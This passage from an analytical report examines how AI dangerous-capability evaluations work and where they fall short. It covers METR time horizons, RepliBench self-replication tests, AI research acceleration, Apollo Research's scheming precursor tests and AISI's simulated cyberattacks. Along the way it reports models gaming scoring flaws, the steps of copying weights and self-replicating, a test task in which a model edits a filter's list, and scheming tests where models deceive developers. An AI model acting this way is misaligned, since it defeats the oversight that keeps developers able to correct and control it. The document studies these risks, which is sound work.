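Kwa and colleagues dropped the levels in their 2025 version of the method. For each model, METR now fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes people. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is eight hours and b is 1. The model should then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is two hours, only a quarter of its 50% horizon. Anyone whose threat model requires reliable work should look at the shorter figure.

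Neither figure means that a model has the same chance of success at every task of a given length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plan made up entirely of tasks at which it always succeeds would be well within its abilities, but the horizon does not show which tasks those are.

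The human times are uncertain too. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals start each task without background, as a new employee would, so someone already familiar with the project would often be faster. METR mostly relies on estimates for the longest tasks. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

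A model's score can also change when only the tasks change. The January revision raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. These differences are mostly within METR's margins of error, but a developer with a three-hour threshold would have found GPT-5 below it before the revision and above it afterwards.

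Even within a fixed set of tasks, doubling the time a task takes people may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming a constant increase in difficulty per doubling. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as equal progress could misjudge how far a model is from a dangerous level.

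The choice of tasks may also make the measure less general than it appears. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that when only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train their models to do. This training may well produce real skill in both fields, but it makes a rise in the horizon weaker evidence that the model has also improved at other long tasks that a harmful plan might need, such as running a business or managing people.

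### The ceiling

In 2024, METR thought it fairly unlikely that its suite would become too easy too soon, because some tasks took experienced people a week. Two years later, the suite was running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR needs such failures to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next leading model, reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR has labelled any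 measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Models may also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them, but the reviewers still have to decide how to score each one. Counting such a run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding it leaves less evidence. If a model cheats often, its horizon can depend heavily on this choice. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in the tests.

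*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published in November, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He says the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a test suite's longest tasks were four times as long as those today's best model can finish, models would be able to finish them in little more than seven months.

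### From one horizon to several threats

METR has used the time horizon to assess several dangers at once. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 considered whether the model might greatly speed up AI research, whether copies of it might survive and spread outside anyone's control, and whether it might systematically mislead or sabotage its developers. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways.

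A horizon of little more than two hours could be evidence against all three threats because each seems to require much longer connected work, in messier conditions than a test's. METR still had to argue what each threat requires. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances about how the model was trained, since training could have concealed the model's abilities or made its written reasoning a poor guide to its behaviour.

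This argument works only while the score is low. Suppose evaluators believed one of the threats needed a 40-hour horizon. GPT-5 would be far below that, but Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes 40, so the model could be above or below the threshold. Even a score clearly above 40 hours would not show that the model was dangerous. The developer would then have to test the threat's other requirements, show that its safeguards work, or measure directly whether the harm has begun.

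METR did the last of these for AI research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for AI research in Anthropic's safety framework. If they had, Anthropic could no longer base a claim of low risk on the models being too weak to reach that threshold.

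The review drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see, which makes the evidence more direct than a time horizon but harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to verify.

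### Replication

A model replicates when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without help. This is an enabling capability because many plans in which a model acts against its developers require it to keep running after the developers try to switch it off. The copies can also do work. One question METR left open in 2024 was what a population of hundreds of thousands of roughly human-level agents might do once they were fairly hard to shut down.

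Replication can also be a threat in itself, because once copies are running on machines that nobody can locate, the developer cannot withdraw the model or correct its faults. The danger depends partly on how quickly companies and governments could find the copies, which no test of the model can measure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a direct test of this ability. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The models tested could rent cloud computers and steal weights from systems with simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that some services require and with setting up copies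 that would last.

The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine when the researchers used only the hardest version of each. These scores count at least one success in ten attempts as a pass. A model that solves a task in 7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of passing by this standard. Ten attempts may be realistic for renting a server, but if a model is trying to steal its own weights, the first failure might alert the security team, so success in a single attempt matters more.

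By the end of 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It still thought models were unlikely to replicate in the real world, because they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

RepliBench is closer to a specific threat than METR's suite, since its tasks come from working backwards from one harmful outcome. It is still not a full scenario test, because it tests the parts separately. A model could have a high average score but always fail one step, and a willing person could help it past that step, for instance by passing an identity check. The results are more useful for finding which steps still stop a model than as a single percentage.

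### AI research

The ability to do AI research is an enabling capability because a model can help build successors with dangerous skills that it lacks itself. Barnes resisted calling it a threat in its own right. The argument for doing so is that it could speed up progress so much that developers would have too little time to test each new model and add safeguards before the next arrives. In 2024, METR suggested that AI systems doing AI research on their own might be even more concerning than systems that can acquire and maintain their own computing power.

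*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an early direct comparison of AI with human researchers, tested models and 61 experts on seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. When both had two hours in total for a problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. So even a test limited to AI research can rank models above or below people depending on how much time it allows. The problems also came with measurable goals, so neither the agents nor the experts had to choose their own.

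AI companies have since begun to measure how agents perform on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

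These figures suggest a horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's real tasks, compared with about a working week on METR's. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the difference discredits the standard charts. He calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from a general capability index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

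Part of the difference comes from whose time is measured. METR bases its task times on people new to the problem, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. That could account for much of the difference at 50% success but not for a factor of 33 at 80%. The longer horizons in his comparison are projections, so they may account for some of the error. His evidence is a good reason not to read a METR horizon as the length of job that an agent can take over in a laboratory. It doesn't show that AI has little effect on research, because an agent that fails at long tasks can still save people a lot of time.

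METR found signs that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, according to conclusions quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with significant uncertainty. People at Anthropic told METR that AI contributed mainly by assisting researchers, not by working alone.

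That finding exposes a gap in METR's protocol and RE-Bench, which both measure what a model can do by itself. If assistance alone can double the pace of progress, a developer that waits for a model to pass a test of independent research will get its warning after the acceleration has begun. METR had already asked in 2024 whether certain narrow abilities might be enough to double the pace or whether AI would have to automate the whole process.

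Estimates of the effect of assistance also have weaknesses. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A twelvefold gain for individuals is hard to compare with a doubling for the company, because people may overestimate their own gains, finish more work of lower value, or spend the time they save waiting for experiments.

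The cause of the doubling is also disputed. METR is confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, since companies can also spend more on things other than training compute, such as staff, data and experiments. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the most informative evidence remains redacted.

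It is also uncertain whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the parts of research that require judgement, such as choosing what to study. Developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much less easily on tasks where success is vague or takes months to confirm. METR's November tests included some tasks of the second kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and their scoring depends on human opinion, but they suggest that a model able to finish a week of engineering work may still need people to decide which work is worth doing.

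## Whether general scores predict specific dangerous abilities

The coverage argument for precursor tests is based on the idea that many harmful plans depend on the same few abilities. If so, models with higher general scores should also do better on tests of particular dangers. Several studies have checked this by comparing scores across dozens or hundreds of models, and one organisation has looked back at whether its own precursor tests gave the warning it expected.

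### One number for many tests

Suppose researchers give 100 models 12 tests each. On a graph with 12 axes, one per test, every model is a point. The first principal component is the direction in which these points are most spread out, and a model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its test scores. Researchers usually rescale the tests first, so that none counts for more just because its scores vary more. They then report what share of the total variation in scores the component captures.

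If the 12 tests were unrelated, the share would be about one-twelfth, or 8%. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, the share would be

(1 + 11r) / 12

A correlation of 0.8 between all the tests therefore gives a share of 82%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single component captured nearly 80% of the variation in 77 openly available models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. This component was roughly an average of all the tests. The next two mainly reflected reasoning and programming, and the three together captured about 97% of the variation.

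They then used a model's values on the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to predict its success rate p on a harder task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))

Researchers estimate a and the three b's from weaker models and use the resulting S-shaped curve to predict how stronger ones will perform. Ruan and colleagues call this an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of a new series trained at increasing sizes. They tested it on four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, meaning the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Curves fitted to small models predicted the performance of larger ones well. The predictions also held for models released after the paper first appeared.

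They had similar success with two benchmarks of agents, which must act over many steps. GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored close to what the curves predicted from much weaker models. This suggests that question-and-answer tests might predict some kinds of unaided work, but the check held out only two top models on one benchmark and one on the other.

The method also works only for tasks that somebody has already thought of and built a test for, because researchers need some models' scores on the harder task to estimate the b's. An observational scaling law might therefore predict when models will pass a known scenario test, but it offers only an argument by analogy that general tests cover plans nobody has listed. If scores on nearly every test written so far rise with the general component, scores on the next one probably will too.

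Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has used this regularity to build a public measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

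Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Tests from different fields correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as tests from the same field (0.79). Individual benchmarks correlate with the index at between 0.46 and 0.96, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is also an input to the index.

Recent studies have replicated the basic finding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component explained 79.4% for the 96 model versions that had scores on all 12 of his benchmarks. The two studies are not fully independent, because both took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis. The share also depends on which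 benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variance. Its benchmarks include games, video and computer use, and many scores were missing and had to be estimated.

### What the single number leaves out

Some of the agreement between tests arises because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Two tests that both cover GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 will therefore appear to agree even if they measure quite different things. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations, and gives METR's time horizons as an example. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, and their average correlation fell from 0.82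 to 0.71. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard of open models appears to be largely a stand-in for model size.

Removing the trend also removes some real improvement, so the lower figures can't be assumed correct. But they are more relevant to the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessments, in which a developer compares a model with a recent one. General scores predict the differences between two models of similar age less well than the differences between models released six years apart.

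After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a second one that was borderline significant. Models at one end of this component did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest towards that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Epoch suggests this reflects Anthropic's priorities.

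The post offers two explanations for why one number captures so much of a model's performance. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but scores rise together because developers work on everything their customers want. Epoch thinks the Claude pattern is a little evidence for the contingent world, and that heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence.

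Benchmark scores would look much the same under the deep and contingent explanations, but precursor tests would work better if the deep one is right. In that case, a general score should predict even a dangerous ability that no developer has tried to improve. If the contingent explanation is right, the score mainly predicts abilities that developers work to improve. Breaking into software overlaps with ordinary programming, so it might keep pace with the general score. Few customers want help growing a pathogen, so that ability might lag well behind, and a developer relying on the general score would then overestimate the danger. The developer would underestimate the danger if someone trained a model specifically to help grow pathogens.

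For ordinary work, a more detailed profile of abilities predicts scores only slightly better than a simple average. Zhu took four benchmarks of professional and tool-using tasks, hid each in turn, and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. When he used a different family of statistical methods, the average predicted better than the factors.

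### Hazard tests and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared general ability with tests that were closer to catastrophic risks. None of the benchmarks in the earlier studies was chosen to represent a catastrophe. They wanted to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability under another name, since a company could use those to present a more capable model as a safer one. They scored each model on the first principal component of 12 general benchmarks, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score. The component captured about 71% of the variance in the chat models' general benchmark scores.

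The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests hazardous knowledge. Its scores correlated with general ability at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a wrong answer as safer. Their measure of general ability is a component that captures 71% of the variance across general benchmarks, so it correlates at about 0.84 with a typical one of them. The hazard questions therefore follow general ability about as closely as the general benchmarks do.

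This correlation supports the coverage argument, but it is between scores on two sets of exam questions. Questions about hazards often test ordinary science as well. In the question bank of *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, 3,469 of the 3,773 knowledge questions cover general prerequisite science. Scores on such a bank probably rise with general ability. The correlation is weaker evidence about tasks that require laboratory skill or attacks that take many steps.

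A correlation also reflects how the models rank, not how much any of them knows. *FUSE* found that accuracy was up to 16.8 percentage points lower on a subset of 138 questions than on the full bank, and concluded that general scientific proficiency overstates operational knowledge of hazards. Models could rank the same on both sets of questions and still all be less dangerous than their general scores suggest.

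*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) measures capability on four axes instead of one. It puts WMDP's biology and chemistry questions on the same axis as graduate-level science exams, and long agentic tasks on a separate axis. If that is right, a science exam should predict hazardous knowledge better than a time horizon does. The result is tentative, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had scores. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes unless it included extra assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last.

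General scores are much less informative about what a model is inclined to do. Ren and colleagues found that models with higher general scores knew more about ethics, with a correlation of 0.82, but were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them. Safety on that second test had a correlation of −0.67 with general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and how safely it was inclined to behave. Inclination matters a great deal when the worry is that a model will act against its developers. It may matter less when a criminal misuses a model, because the criminal supplies the intent, although the model's willingness to help still matters.

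### Apollo Research's back-test

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reviews two generations of tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not share. In May 2024 Apollo built tests of two abilities that it considered necessary components of scheming. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself, which let it check whether results on the earlier tests had predicted results on the later ones.

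Some of the precursor tests measured self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about itself. In one, a model has to write an email containing a mild swear word, but a filter scrambles the word whenever the model writes it. The model must notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. Other tests measured theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one, a user asks the model to order supplies for a gender reveal party. The model has to read the doctor's email to place the order, then delete two emails and avoid revealing the baby's sex.

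The scheming tests give a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something different. Apollo records whether the model deceives or subverts them. Tests in both suites come in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints as the difficulty rises. The easy version of one scheming test tells the model to look for a way to achieve its goal, for example by copying itself elsewhere. The hard version only tells the model to achieve its goal and to repeat the goal at every step.

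Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded the success rates. It first compared these rates with a general ability index from Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for the scheming tests, and the second figure was not statistically significant. With only 22 models, the margins of error are wide. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursors and −0.01 to 0.71 for scheming, so scheming scores might have almost no relationship with general ability or a fairly strong one. The precursors' high correlation also has a drawback, because it implies that about two-thirds of the variation in their scores reflected general ability, which a developer could have measured with an ordinary index.

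To use precursors as an alarm, a developer needs a score that triggers action and a scheming score that counts as dangerous. Apollo tried ten values for each, making 100 pairs at each level of difficulty, and looked for two kinds of error:

| | Scheming score below its threshold | Scheming score above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Precursor score below its threshold** | Correctly no alarm | Miss |
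| **Precursor score above its threshold** | False alarm | Correct alarm |

Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 for the precursors and 0.1 for scheming. A model that scores 0.2 on the precursors and 0.15 on scheming is a miss, because it exceeds the scheming threshold without reaching the precursor threshold. Lowering the precursor threshold to 0.15 would catch it, but might also flag models that hardly scheme at all.

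Apollo cared more about misses than false alarms. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for almost trivial reasons, as in a pair that set the scheming threshold at 0.85. Many pairs produced misses even though the precursor threshold was no lower than the scheming one. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions. The true rates may be higher, since a developer that picks the best of 100 pairs after seeing results for 22 models should expect that pair to do worse on the next model.

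Two further checks gave similar results. If the precursor abilities develop first, models should score higher on precursor tests than on scheming tests of the same difficulty. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo also fitted a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but it explained little of the variation. Easy precursor tests predicted easy scheming scores better than the harder precursor tests predicted the harder scheming scores. Overall, Apollo rated the predictive power as low to medium, depending on the analysis, and found the hard versions neutral or misleading.

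The poor straight-line fit is the least worrying of these results. An ability may be necessary for scheming but not sufficient, so many models could score high on the precursor test and low on scheming. In the earlier invented example, the precursor test missed no dangerous models but also flagged 40 harmless ones, so the correlation between being flagged and being dangerous is only 0.33.

Misses are more serious, because a model cannot scheme without an ability that scheming requires. Each miss means that either scheming requires less of the ability than the threshold assumed, or the test failed to detect the ability. Apollo attributes the misses on the hard versions to flawed tests, which often depended on one unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something is altering the model's own output. Very capable models often did not check for this and scored zero.

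Apollo advises evaluators to try to measure the dangerous ability directly before settling for a precursor. It also calls its study a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a published paper, and says both suites could be much better. Its scheming tests mix ability with inclination, so a model that could scheme but is not inclined to would get a low score, and a correct warning about its ability would look like a false alarm. This could explain some of the weak correlation, but it seems less likely to explain the misses.

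The advice is sensible where a direct test is possible and late notice is acceptable, though Apollo accepts that evaluators cannot always build such a test. The results show that choosing plausible components of a threat as precursors is not enough, although better precursors might still work. A developer should therefore check its precursors against the target once a test of the target exists.

The study is also better evidence about early warning than about coverage. Apollo chose both precursors because it thought one threat required them, much as Pistillo and Stix placed similar abilities at the start of their chain for scheming. To test coverage, researchers would need to measure a broad ability, such as carrying out long tasks unaided, and test directly for several unrelated dangers. They could then look for models that lack the broad ability but pass one of the direct tests.

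### Why the next model may break the pattern

Correlations across models reflect what developers have built so far, mostly by similar methods. As Krakauer points out, language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies optimise them for known benchmarks. General ability and hazardous knowledge have risen together under these conditions, but they may diverge if a developer trains a model on dangerous material or makes it unlearn that material.

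Specialised models are the clearest case of general scores missing a specific ability. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is very capable in its own field. The genetic-sequence models in the virus-design study that CSIS described would be hard to score on such an index at all, because they were not built to answer mathematics questions or write software.

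A high correlation gives little protection against one such exception. If a general index and a hazard test ranked 26 models in the same order, except that the model 13th from the bottom in general ability came top in the hazard test, the rank correlation would still be 0.94. That is higher than any of the three correlations that Ren and colleagues found for hazardous knowledge. A developer that skipped the hazard test for models with middling general scores would miss the most dangerous of the 26.

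New training methods can shift the relationship for many models at once. Ruan and colleagues found an outlier in Phi, a family of models trained on artificially generated text. Phi gained much more ability from a given amount of computing power than other families did, and it began to benefit earlier from step-by-step reasoning. The researchers warned that their study did not cover fine-tuning or heavy use of computing power while a model is answering, and did not account for test questions leaking into training data. Companies have since come to rely on models trained to reason at length before answering.

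Krakauer found a possible effect of that change. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group contains four models, which is too few to establish that the pattern changed, and the first component of any four models explains at least a third of the variance. Zhu's much larger set of scores from July 2026, well into the period of reasoning models, again has one dominant component. A new method may therefore disturb the pattern until other developers adopt it and models become similar again. The risk is greatest before then, while a developer is judging the first models of a new kind by a relationship estimated from the old kind.

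To learn how far general ability extends, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training and checking whether their scores follow the general component. Outsiders cannot tell which tests would be unusual because they do not know what the models saw in training. Developers know more about the training data and could run the check themselves, including on hazards they have deliberately excluded from it.

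## Simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many models on both isolated security puzzles and simulated attacks against whole networks. Comparing the results is a more direct check on narrow tests than correlating exam scores, because a simulated attack has a target and an end goal that a model either reaches or does not.

### From single puzzles to a whole attack

AISI's puzzles are mostly capture-the-flag exercises. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite contains 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a skill, such as cryptography or working out what a finished program does, on a self-contained system.

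In a cyber range, the model has to move through several connected machines, and it often needs what it gained on one to reach the next. It must decide where to look, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Evaluators can also see where each attempt stopped, which a pass rate over unrelated puzzles does not show.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

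Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the complete attempts.

Long chains magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a model cannot retry, a model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time finishes the chain in 30% of attempts. Raising the rate per step to 98.4% doubles that to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry, but the example shows why success at a whole attack can rise quickly even when scores on its parts barely change.

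AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure such a change well. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large between the two versions would have appeared 37% of the time. The improvement is probably real, though, because the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

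Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, and AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. When a model fails early in an attack, the test doesn't show whether it could have completed the later steps. To find out, evaluators would have to test the industrial steps separately or start the model further along.

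### Which steps matter to an attacker

Counting completed steps gives each one the same weight, although attackers may already find many of them easy. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Mikel Rodriguez, Raluca Ada Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to distinguish between steps. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat-intelligence staff, and drew up seven typical attack chains.

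For each attack chain, the researchers looked for stages where time, skill or money was a bottleneck and asked whether AI could greatly reduce the amount needed. They then built 50 challenges covering the different stages, so a model's results indicate which part of an attack it might make easier and where defenders should concentrate.

DeepMind's approach would help to interpret a range score. Four more steps on The Last Ones might matter a great deal if they include a stage that stops most criminals, but very little if cheap tools already do the same work. A range can also show whether a model that passes the separate challenges can join the stages together. But the choice of bottlenecks is based on past attacks by people. A model that works for hours at little cost might make practical a slow method that human attackers never bothered with, and there would be little evidence of it in past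 attacks.

### Whether the narrow tasks gave warning

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the time horizon on its narrow tasks at an 80% success rate. Experts have attempted more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI relies on estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI calculated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's data on software tasks. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

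Extrapolating the trend would not have predicted a completed attack on The Last Ones in April. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to 20 hours takes a little over six doublings, or about 29 months at the faster rate. Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range after roughly six months.

Much of this gap comes from comparing different success rates, three in ten and 80%. On METR's logistic curve with b set to 1, a model that succeeds 30% of the time at 20-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of a little over two hours. Two hours is about three doublings, or 14 months, from 16 minutes. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) on each narrow task, to keep results comparable over time, but allowed 100 million on the range. The higher limit might explain the rest of the gap, though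 nobody has shown that it does.

Harder narrow tasks were better at ranking the models than at showing when one would first finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview 68.6%, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also the first two models to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch, and in three according to AISI's later account. Easier tasks would have hidden Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the "apprentice" challenges, broadly in line with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

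By May, even AISI's longest narrow tasks were no longer informative. Only six take experts eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time despite the token limit. The newer version, allowed 40 times as many tokens, still failed the 20-hour range in four attempts out of ten. The range is less than twice as long as the longest narrow task, so length alone seems unlikely to explain the failures. Sustaining a chain of dependent steps is probably a separate difficulty, which the narrow tasks do not measure.

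The narrow tasks showed that models were improving quickly and, at the hardest level, which ones were ahead. They did not show when a model would complete an attack or how reliably. AISI does not calculate time horizons from its ranges because two ranges were too few, so it had no measured relationship between narrow-task and range results with which to forecast one from the other.

### Defences and a harder network

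AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks where someone had already given it access. The range had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

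Its next major test addressed some of these gaps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, who had built a path into the network, AISI did not know whether one existed. The models received only the objective of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems.

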